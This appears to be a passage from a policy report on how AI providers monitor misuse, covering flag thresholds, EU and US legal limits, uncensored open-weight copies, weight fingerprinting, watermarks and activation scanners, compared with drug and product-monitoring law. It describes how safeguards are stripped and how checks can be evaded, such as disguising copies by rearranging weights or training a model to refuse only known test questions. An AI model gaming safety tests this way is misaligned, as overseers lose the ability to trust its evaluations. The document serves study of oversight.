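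Counting flags per account can help even more. Suppose the harmless conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, the dangerous ones come from five accounts with 20 each, and staff review only accounts with three or more flags. The five dangerous accounts will have about 19 flags each. If false alarms occur at random, the chance that a harmless account gets three or more is about 120 × 0.001³, or one in eight million, so staff would review almost no harmless accounts.

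In practice, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist may set off a classifier every working day and collect more flags than most criminals, and a careful criminal may have very few flags on any one account. Still, the calculation shows why providers want to connect events over time, and why it matters whether they are allowed to store any data.

Providers also cannot always tell which conversations are dangerous. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. Its biology classifier let most of this through by design, since it targets help for novices with known biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts,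 most of them ordinary civilian science. Even with the full text, a reviewer could still be unsure whether the rest were harmful.

### Limits in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company handles information about identifiable people, which includes scanning their chats. The company needs a legal basis, which for misuse detection will often be its "legitimate interests". To rely on this basis, the company must have a genuine and lawful purpose, the scanning must be necessary for that purpose, and the user's interests must not outweigh the company's. Preventing fraud is a legitimate purpose, so the argument is usually about the other two conditions. A provider can defend automated scanning more easily than routine human reading, and 30 days of storage more easily than three years.

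The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sexuality, religion and political opinions. People discuss all of these with chatbots, and a provider cannot detect that a message is about someone's illness without processing it. Legitimate interests alone do not justify processing this information, so the provider will need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a specific provision in law. People may also be entitled to human review of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, which could include the automatic closure of an account they depend on for work.

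The EU's ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications. It generally forbids outsiders from intercepting or storing messages without the users' consent, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and email as well as phone calls. But EU telecoms law defines these services as connecting people with one another, so the confidentiality rule probably does not cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. It is more likely to apply when an assistant joins a group chat, where the other members may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

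The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, bans public authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor everything they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still order an intermediary to deal with specific illegal content. The ban does not stop companies from searching voluntarily, and OpenAI reports the results of such searches as "own-initiative content moderation".

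The ban is older than the DSA, and the EU's Court of Justice has connected it to fundamental rights. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian music rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for illegal file-sharing. The court rejected such an order, citing the provider's freedom to run its business and the customers' rights to data protection and to receive and share information.

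It is less clear whether the ban on general monitoring duties protects AI services. The DSA's first article, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), limits the law's purpose to the market for intermediary services, which transmit or store other people's content. Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that the law treats these services leniently and spares them general monitoring duties because they lack editorial control. A chatbot's answers are hard to fit into this scheme because most of them appear to be the service's own creation rather than a third party's. Il Sole 24 Ore also points out this inconsistency.

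On 31 August 2026 the European Commission nevertheless designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first AI chatbot to receive that designation, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). Anthropic accepts that the DSA covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai but not others.

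If ChatGPT is an intermediary, OpenAI can invoke the ban on general monitoring for it. But the designation also requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, and it would struggle to do that without studying how people use the service. A model that companies reach through an API probably falls outside the DSA, because it generates answers rather than passing on other people's posts or web pages. In that case, the ban would not protect the model's provider, and the EU could require the provider to monitor the model without contradicting the DSA. Such a law would still have to respect the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

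### Why American law requires reports but not searches

US online services must report child sexual abuse material but need not look for it, and there is a constitutional reason not to require them to search.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, so prosecutors can generally use what the company finds. If Congress ordered every provider to scan its users' conversations for evidence of crime, a defendant could argue that the provider had acted as the government's agent. The scan would then be a warrantless government search of millions of people, with no reason to suspect most of them. A court that agreed could exclude the evidence, which might make offenders harder to convict.

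A private search can count as a government search even if the government did not directly order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered drug and alcohol tests by private railways, some required by federal rules and others only permitted. The Court treated even the permitted tests as government searches because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the tests done and wanted access to the results.

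The boundary between private and government searches has also been disputed after a company makes a report. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched the hash of one image attached to an email. NCMEC opened the email, that image and three other attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC, though formally a private non-profit, was a government entity or agent and had carried out a search.

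A monitoring law is still possible. In *Skinner* the Supreme Court went on to uphold the tests because they were meant to prevent accidents rather than gather evidence for prosecutions. A law that required providers to look for dangerous uses of their models and report patterns to a safety regulator would have a better chance of being upheld than one that required them to report every flagged use to the police. Courts would also have to decide how much privacy people can expect in a chatbot conversation. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that people can reasonably expect privacy in email stored with a provider, and a long exchange with a chatbot can be at least as personal.

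### Customers whose contracts forbid storage

According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), when a customer has a zero data retention contract, classifiers can still check each interaction as it passes through, but they cannot compare it with earlier ones. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them.

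Anthropic decided that this was not enough for its most capable models and introduced 30-day storage. It expected the decision to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's misuse report partly supports the decision. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

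OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Either the customer keeps the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI can act on that information, but its staff cannot read the conversations unless the customer shares them.

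Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also let customers keep the records, so Anthropic and OpenAI are closer than their public disagreement suggests. Both accept that software has to compare conversations over time, and both offer a way to do this without their own staff reading the conversations. The main difference is that Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, while OpenAI also receives a signal itself.

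Sending flags to the customer works well if someone has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to stop the thief and knows which activity is its own, but it works badly if the customer is misusing the model. Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible customers, which should reduce that risk. OpenAI could use its signal to cut off a dishonest customer, but only without seeing the evidence, and an honest customer would have to hand over confidential text to prove the signal was wrong.

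### Privacy and its price

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and some will hold back if they think a stranger might read what they write. Even if the provider's own staff behave perfectly, a hacker can steal stored conversations, and a court can order the provider to hand them over. From January to June 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests.

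Defenders of monitoring can reply that it requires people to read very few messages. The model already processes every message to answer it, so a classifier that processes it again and keeps nothing adds little intrusion. Aggregate analysis can find new forms of misuse without revealing who is responsible, and customer-held storage allows comparisons over time without giving the provider a readable archive.

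This reply works for most of monitoring, but not for the last step. A person ought to read the conversation before a provider closes someone's account or calls the police, and a method that hides individuals cannot identify which conversation to read. In the worked example, staff who read every flag from the first classifier would read about 10,000 harmless conversations to find 95 dangerous ones. With the second model, they would read about 200 harmless conversations, or one in every 50,000, to find 86 dangerous ones. Reading that many harmless conversations seems reasonable if the danger is a serious attack, but much less so if it is a breach of the terms of service.

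Toxicologists, security researchers and crime novelists would be overrepresented among the 200, and some would appear repeatedly. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most powerful capabilities in advanced biology is through programmes for trusted users. A virologist who joined such a programme might set off fewer false alarms, but she would first have to tell the provider who she was and where she worked.

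## What providers can find out about copies they do not control

A provider that releases open weights never receives users' conversations, but it can search public websites for altered copies of its model. It can count these copies, often work out which model they came from, and test whether they still refuse harmful requests.

### Counting uncensored models

The most detailed recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The AI security company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for uncensored models. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

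That left 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed redistributions, which are copies that someone has shrunk or converted to run on ordinary computers. The other 725 entries were merges and malicious datasets.

At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of these accounts published only one. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, published 36% and takes requests from the public. A provider that watched these three accounts would find about half of the compressed copies, but it would have to follow hundreds of accounts to find the originals.

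Removing an original does little, because it leaves behind an average of 2.4 compressed copies. One prolific account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, from which others made about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Closing the accounts of the three largest redistributors would remove more, but 10a Labs does not report how many models are available only from them. One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 redistributions. 10a Labs writes that copies persist elsewhere, but does not say how many. Closing RichardErkhov, another of the three, would mostly remove ordinary models, because only a small part of its more than 26,000 models are uncensored.

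New models also appear faster now. Producers published about 89 originals a month before a tool released in late 2025 automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. GitHub pages often reveal more about purpose than a model's own page does. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or for writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, a tool that runs models on the user's own computer and has its own model library, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A provider that searched only Hugging Face would therefore miss an important part of the supply of uncensored models.

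These figures don't measure use or harm. An advertised malware generator may never have produced working malware, and a fraudster can do a lot of damage with an ordinary chatbot. The search also left out private copies and other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. If one in ten of the "originals" were mislabelled, about 3,120 would remain, plus any real ones GPT-5 had wrongly rejected.

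### An earlier study with a broader definition

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, had already found 11,598 models by July 2025. This is close to 10a Labs' total, but the study used a broader definition that includes any model without proper safeguards, even if it never had any. The most downloaded example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral AI itself released without moderation mechanisms. The ten most popular models account for about 47% of all downloads in the study. Seven of them are original releases by Mistral AI or the research group EleutherAI, so the download totals show little about demand for altered copies.

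Lin and colleagues make more use of how models are related. They mapped which models and datasets came from which others, then trained a program on about 2,400 labelled models to classify the rest by their descriptions and their links to other models and datasets. On labelled models, the program was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search and 85.4% for a language model that read only the descriptions. The 85.4% figure gives a rough idea of how 10a Labs' sorting might perform, though 10a Labs used GPT-5, a stronger model than the one Lin and colleagues used.

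The 84 flagged models that were tested answered 69% of harmful prompts without refusing, while 22 models with safeguards, tested for comparison, answered 23%.

The two studies give different figures for the share of applications that are malicious. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications on GitHub that used uncensored models. Two reviewers judged most of them benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content. One of them, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler. 10a Labs' figure of 25% comes from a later and larger sample, a different definition and an automated classifier, so it is not evidence that the malicious share has quadrupled.

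Lin and colleagues also looked for commercial services and found 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text generation. They examined network traffic, settings pages and users' discussions, but could identify the models behind only 65 of the websites. At least 52 of the 65 used uncensored models. One, an erotic role-play service called Muah.AI, had renamed its models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)", and the researchers identified them from its users' chat forum. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. A provider could investigate in the same way, but this takes staff time and did not identify the models behind most of the websites.

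### Tracing a copy to its parent

The easiest way to find a model's parent is to read what the uploader wrote. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but uploaders can leave it empty and nobody verifies it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 model pages and found that about 60% gave no useful information about the model's parentage. Many of the others named only the original ancestor. The paper estimated that about 165,000 pages, or one in five, named the immediate parent.

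People modify models repeatedly. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have gone through two or more rounds of modification. If one person removes a model's refusals and another compresses the result, the compressed model's page may name only the original model and not mention that the refusals were removed.

The weights themselves are better evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A simple test takes numbers from the same positions in both models, calls the two lists *a* and *b*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

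- similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 with its parent and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

Their tool combines this test with three others and reads only 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, which takes about two minutes on a laptop. It picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. If given the candidate parents, it can also estimate how much each one contributed to a merged model. The author of one merged model had published its proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

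The test produced no false alarms, but it made only 107 comparisons, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. If a provider compared its model with all of them, that rate would produce about 2,700 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, and theirs reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a certain parent. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a known descendant whose developer had added layers.

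In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of the two models, where unrelated models usually score 0.3–0.7. Huawei denied the accusation.

People can also disguise a copy by rearranging its weights so that it behaves the same but a position-by-position comparison fails. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get around this by comparing products of weight matrices, which stay the same when someone reorders or rescales the units inside a layer. Their method correctly separated three descendants of Llama 2 from seven unrelated models of similar design. The threshold is the highest score among those seven, so a new unrelated model could still exceed it by chance up to one time in eight. The method also shows only that two models have a common ancestor, so establishing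 which came first requires dates or other records.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation into a newly initialised model, because the new model inherits none of the old one's weights. A fingerprint based on behaviour might detect it, but can mistake similar training for shared ancestry. *TokenPrint* (2026) puts 250 fixed questions to each model and compares the words that its internal states favour. Models trained separately on identical data overlapped by 0.48, while fine-tunes of the same base model overlapped by only 0.39. In a test on five variants of DeepSeek's R1, the method ranked the correct base model first for one variant and second for the other four. It is accurate enough to help choose which models to investigate, but not to prove where a model came from.

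### Watermarks in the weights

A provider can also watermark its model before release. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that software can detect. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) explains that an open-weight model needs the watermark in its weights, so that ordinary use produces marked text. Users can switch off a watermark that a separate program adds.

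Watermarks are the only one of these methods that might reveal a private copy, because the provider needs only the model's output to check for them. But they weaken when people modify the model. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a watermark on Llama-3-8B with a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector recognised only 17% of the marked texts. Merging the marked model in equal parts with the original reduced detection to 28%. Compression reduced detection much less. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after fine-tuning on instructions, a watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, which is what most misuse would produce.

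Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for searching the open internet, since a million ordinary posts would produce 10,000 false matches. Short texts also contain too few words to show a watermark clearly. A watermark could help a provider check a long document that a victim or the police send in, but a negative result would prove very little.

### Testing whether the safeguards are intact

Even a reliable lineage test cannot distinguish a hospital's fine-tune from an uncensored model. The direct way to tell them apart is to send the copy harmful requests and see whether it refuses. Someone who wants to hide a modification can train the model to refuse well-known test questions while answering other harmful ones, so researchers have also looked for damage inside the model.

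*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The scanner gives the model 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. It averages the activations for each group, then measures how far apart the groups are along the line between the two averages. Models with intact safety training usually separate the groups clearly. A gap above 3.5 standard deviations passes, 2.0 to 3.5 is a warning, and anything lower is critical. The scanner repeats the test for two other safety-related distinctions, and all three tests together take 10–40 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

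Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven were ordinary assistants, two were base models that had never received safety training, and five were uncensored. To check the thresholds, Messenger recalculated them 14 times, each time leaving out a different model and then classifying it. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%).

| Model | Gap (standard deviations) | Harmful requests answered | First test |
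|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.66 | 5% | Pass |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncensored | 4.54 | 100% | Pass |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored Llama 3.1 | 5.45 | 97% | Pass |
| Dolphin 2.9, an uncensored Llama 3 | 1.32 | 95% | Critical |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, original | 1.39 | 95% | Critical |

The Mistral result counts as an error because the model is an official release labelled as an ordinary assistant. But it answered nearly every harmful request, so the scanner was arguably right about its safeguards. The scanner failed more seriously on the uncensored Gemma and DarkIdol, which passed despite answering almost everything. The measurements were also imprecise. In 26 of 42 cases, the 95% confidence interval included the pass mark, so a different set of questions could have changed the result.

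A second test compares the direction of the line with that of a clean original. Messenger reports that this test catches the uncensored Gemma. However, the average similarity was about 0.83, above the stated pass mark of 0.80, so the result depends on which layers one examines. DarkIdol passes this test as well. Messenger recommends the scanner only as a first check, followed by tests of behaviour for any model that passes. Running 20 harmful requests takes another two or three minutes per model.

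### What the sharing platforms can see and do

A model-sharing platform has the files of every copy on its site, including private ones, along with the uploaders' account details and a record of download requests. It can scan a model when it is uploaded, attach a warning, restrict access or delete it. But like the provider, it cannot see what happens to a model after someone downloads it.

| | Provider of the original | Sharing platform | Company running a copy as a service |
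|---|---|---|---|
| Public copies | Yes, if it searches | All those on its own site | The ones it runs |
| Private copies | No | Those stored on its site | The ones it runs |
| Prompts and answers | No | No, unless it also runs the model | Yes |
| Power to stop distribution | Can ask for removal | Can delete from its own site | Can stop offering the model |

Hugging Face has used little of this power against uncensored models. According to Lin and colleagues, it acted only when users reported them. They found that 16.5% of the models in their study had a label restricting the audience. That share would probably be higher among deliberately uncensored copies alone, since the study also counted base models that never had safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that platforms can struggle to identify models that break their rules, partly because there are so many of them.

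A hosting platform could search for copies on behalf of every provider. Hugging Face could run a lineage test on each upload, add the parent model's name if it is missing, and notify the original provider. It could also compare hashes to block exact copies of files it has already deleted, though changing a single weight changes the hash. Neither measure would affect copies on other platforms. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, including 2,473 on OpenCSG and 1,670 on ModelScope. After being told of the findings, OpenCSG and another Chinese platform, WiseModel, promised to improve their services.

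### What a provider can find at reasonable cost

A provider can realistically keep track of public copies. At the peak in early 2026, 10a Labs counted about 1,080 new uploads a month. Over the whole period, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each accounted for about 30% of uncensored models. If that share held at the peak, each company would have had to check about 320 new models a month, or roughly ten a day. For ten small models, a lineage test, an activation scan and 20 harmful requests would take about an hour of computing time, plus the downloads. One employee could review the results and also read reports of abuse from the public. The same tests would take much more computing time for the largest models.

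Download counts can help the provider decide which copies to examine first. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that these counts correlate strongly with other measures of use, such as how much text each model processes on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. But the counts can overstate or understate use. For example, a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers may add only one download to the count.

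Searching will not reveal what people do in private. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes how someone can fine-tune a small model to imitate another person's writing. About 75 of that person's emails are enough, and the training takes a few hours on a $1,200 graphics card. The model can then write a 200-word email in about 20 seconds on a laptop. The compute used is far below the EU's one-third threshold, and the modifier has no reason to upload the result. The original provider might see a single download from months earlier, and would learn of any fraud only if a victim, an investigator or the police traced an email back to its model.

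## The duty to monitor in medicines, device and product law

Drug companies usually learn of harm through reports from doctors, patients or medical journals. Regulators require companies to pass these reports on by set deadlines, and in a few areas they also require companies to look for harm themselves. Courts have had to decide whether a manufacturer must track what other people add to or remove from its product.

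### What a drug company must collect and report

The main US rule for approved drugs is *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It covers any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". A heart attack the day after a first dose counts, even if the patient smoked for forty years. One case rarely shows whether the drug caused the harm, and a company that could leave out cases it thought unrelated might never see a pattern. A company that files a report may still deny that its drug caused harm.

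The company must promptly review everything it receives from any source, in any country, including journals, unpublished papers and its own studies. It needs written procedures for doing this.

Suppose a nurse phones to say that a patient on a new painkiller has died of liver failure. The company checks whether the event is serious, a category that includes death, immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. It also checks whether the event is unexpected, meaning the drug's current label does not list it. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, liver failure is unexpected because it is more severe. If the event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it. It must then investigate and send any new information within another 15 days. If it learns nothing more, it keeps a record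 of its attempts to find out.

If the label had already listed liver failure, the death would go into the next periodic report. The company files these reports every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. They cover most of the remaining events, including minor ones, and describe what the company has done in response, such as changing the label. The company must keep its records for ten years. If it fails to keep them or to report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

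A packer or distributor whose name is on the label has the same 15-day duty. It can instead pass its serious cases within five days to the company that holds the approval. A similar rule could work for a cloud company that sells another company's model.

The rule that nobody has to prove a cause has one exception. A company needs to send a 15-day report of an event in a post-approval study only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

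Doctors and patients in the United States can generally choose whether to report a drug reaction, either to the FDA's MedWatch programme or to the company. A report to the company starts the clock on its own reporting deadline. The rule is strict about recording and reporting reactions but requires much less active searching for them. A company must read the reports it receives, but it does not have to contact a sample of patients to ask about their health. The duty is tied to the drug's approval, so it lasts as long as the company holds that approval, even if the company sells very little of the drug.

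### Overdose, abuse and off-label use

The US rule expressly includes overdose, "whether accidental or intentional", and drug abuse. If someone steals tablets, crushes them and dies after injecting them, the manufacturer must report the death once it learns of it. The rule also lists the development of drug dependency or abuse as an example of an event that can be serious without hospitalisation. A parallel rule in the eCFR uses the same definition for prescription drugs sold without an approved application.

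Off-label use means taking a drug for a purpose, at a dose or in a group of patients that the regulator has not approved. The US rule does not mention it, but the definition of an adverse event is not limited to approved uses. Each report must also give the dose and the diagnosis, so the FDA can see when a use was off-label. Since a 2010 reform, EU law on monitoring medicines has explicitly covered harm from use outside the terms of the approval, including misuse and abuse, and it also requires companies to give regulators data on such use.

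By analogy, an AI provider could not leave a harm out of its reports because the user had jailbroken the model or broken the terms of service. It is less clear whether a jailbreak that hurt nobody would count as an adverse event. A patient who takes a drug off-label and feels fine has not had one. But the US definition includes a drug's failure to work as expected, and a successful jailbreak is arguably the same kind of failure in a safeguard.

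### The FDA's new reporting system

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform to replace seven databases. It immediately took over from FAERS, the main database for drugs, and from the databases for vaccines and animal products. Those for medical devices, food and tobacco were due to follow by the end of May. According to the FDA, the seven databases handled about six million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report.

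The main change for outsiders is that AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. The FDA also plans to use it for consumer complaints and whistleblowers' submissions, and to use AI tools to digitise reports and remove private details. Drug companies' reporting duties stayed the same.

Publishing reports faster does not make them more reliable. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that it is unclear how the FDA will check claims it publishes in real time. Users must accept a disclaimer before seeing the data. Reed Smith, a law firm that advises companies, explains that the disclaimer states that reports may be incomplete or wrong, do not confirm a cause and cannot show how common an event is. The firm expects claimants' experts to misread the data anyway. An AI provider might have the same worry about a public database of incidents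 involving its models.

### Devices, ordered studies and health records

Medical devices resemble AI models more closely than pills do, since many contain software and depend on an operator who can make mistakes. US rules give a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer has only five working days to report if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

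Unlike the drug rule, the device rules require at least a possible link between the product and the harm. But they go further in other ways. They count user error as a possible cause, and they require manufacturers to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, such as a pump delivering ten times the set dose while no patient is connected, if a repeat would probably cause death or serious injury. The manufacturer's report must include what it could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device. Hospitals and nursing homes must also report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

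The FDA can also order a manufacturer under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to study certain higher-risk devices, such as long-term implants. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and generally 15 months to start. The study normally lasts no more than three years, whereas the duty to report has no end date. In 2012 the FDA ordered such studies of surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, and many manufacturers stopped selling the product rather than carry them out.

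The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a system for collecting and analysing data "actively and systematically" throughout a device's lifetime. The manufacturer must set out in a written plan how it will use complaints, the scientific literature and public information about similar devices, and at what thresholds it will reconsider the risks. The effort should be proportionate to the risk, so a maker of bandages can do much less than a maker of pacemakers.

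Regulators can also search health records without waiting for anyone to report. The FDA's Sentinel system uses records held by insurers and healthcare providers. The FDA sends them a program, they run it on their own records, and they return mainly totals. Unlike a database of reports, Sentinel shows how many people took a drug and stayed well.

This made a difference for the blood thinner dabigatran. The FDA received many reports of serious bleeding after the drug's launch in 2010. In 2012 it compared new users' records and found no higher rate of bleeding than with warfarin, the older alternative. A later FDA study of older patients found more stomach and intestinal bleeding, but fewer strokes and deaths. Companies that host open-weight models could answer similar queries about their traffic without giving a provider their customers' conversations, but nobody could run such queries on models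 that people run on their own computers.

### The Honda case and other firms' accessories

German law comes closest to requiring a manufacturer to monitor other people's changes to its product. Its courts developed a "duty of product observation" from the general principle that anyone who creates a danger must take reasonable steps to control it. *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers* (Schwenzer, 1987), a study of recalls and warnings, traces the duty to a 1940 case about an importer who assembled taxis from American parts. At first he could not have known that the brakes were badly designed, but complaints accumulated. The court held that once he recognised the danger, he had to do whatever was reasonable to avert it.

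In 1981 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that manufacturers of mass-produced goods must watch for unknown harmful properties, find out about other dangerous consequences of use and keep up with the relevant science. The case involved a fungicide that had not changed, but a fungus had become resistant to it. Similarly, an unchanged model's safeguards can fail when users find new jailbreaks.

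The Honda case extended the duty to monitor to other firms' products. A man was riding a Honda Gold Wing on a German motorway at 140–150 km/h when the motorcycle began to swerve and hit the central barrier. He died at the scene. The motorcycle swerved because a handlebar fairing, which Honda had neither made nor sold, reduced the front wheel's grip at high speed. His parents sued, arguing that Honda and its German sales company should have warned riders.

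On 9 December 1986 the Federal Court of Justice held that the accessory's manufacturer is mainly responsible for the safety of the combination. But the motorcycle also contributes to the danger, so its manufacturer has a duty as well. According to Klinger's dissertation on the case, *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht bezüglich Fremdzubehörteilen* (1998), this duty covers accessories that the product needs, those that the manufacturer has made provision for and those in common use. If there is a specific sign of danger, the product's manufacturer may itself have to test the accessory. Honda's German sales company shared the duty to monitor because it was Honda's only representative in the country.

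The court based its reasoning partly on medicines law. German drug companies had to warn patients about interactions with other medicines, including those that reached the market later, and the court saw no reason to exempt other manufacturers completely from a similar duty. Klinger reports that legal scholars disagreed about whether rules written for medicines could support a general principle.

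The car industry objected that nobody could monitor the whole accessory market, and that the judgment shifted liability from accessory makers to the makers of the main product. Brenner's (2025) dissertation on product observation for digital products, *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, accepts the judgment for accessories that a product needs or that its maker has recommended or provided for, because the maker has then helped to create the danger. If an accessory is merely popular, Brenner argues, the maker has only sold a sound product, and Brenner finds it hard to see why that should be enough to create a duty to monitor the accessory.

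This distinction is useful for AI models. A provider that publishes fine-tuning code for its model, or a standard way to attach adapters, has provided for changes much as a motorcycle maker does by adding mounting points. An uncensored copy that a stranger makes with other tools is closer to the popular accessory. The industry's objection about cost is weaker here because public copies are fairly cheap to find and test.

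But the Honda duty mainly leads to warnings, and a warning helps only if the recipient wants to avoid the harm. The rider would presumably have removed the fairing if he had known of the danger. Someone who downloads an uncensored model to write fraudulent letters already knows that its safeguards are missing. A warning could still help a company that installs a modified model without realising that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The provider would need to word it carefully, because warnings about another firm's product can conflict with competition law, as Klinger discusses at length.

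German law treats misuse in a similar way. Manufacturers have to warn about dangers from foreseeable misuse unless the relevant users already know about them, according to the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL). They do not have to guard against every careless act, as the Federal Court of Justice held in a case about a water heater (BGH, 2013). What counts as foreseeable can also change after a sale, and a manufacturer can notice this only by continuing to monitor how people use its product. Brenner explains that as more people misuse a product in the same way and believe that this is acceptable, the misuse increasingly becomes a foreseeable use that the manufacturer has to consider.

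Brenner also argues that when a manufacturer knew of a danger at release but could not prevent it, and a remedy appears later, the manufacturer must at least tell users about the remedy. It chose to sell the product despite the danger and is best placed to learn of the remedy. It has no such duty if the product was safe by the standards of its time and has merely become outdated. Providers of open-weight models know at release that people can remove a model's refusals. If researchers found a reliable way to prevent this, then by Brenner's argument, the provider would have to tell the model's users, though the provider could not make them switch to a protected version.

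The duty of product observation has no fixed end date, but Brenner describes it as weakening over time. A duty to recall a product can weaken into a duty to warn.

### Warnings after sale in American law

American courts usually start from what the manufacturer has already learned. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a seller is liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. The seller must have known, or had reason to know, of a substantial risk. The people at risk must be identifiable, unlikely to know of the danger, and reachable with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

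According to the Institute's commentary, constant monitoring of products in use is usually too burdensome to require. A seller may still have to investigate if it has good reason to suspect a serious new risk. The commentary treats prescription drugs and medical devices differently, because courts have traditionally expected their makers to keep testing and monitoring them after sale.

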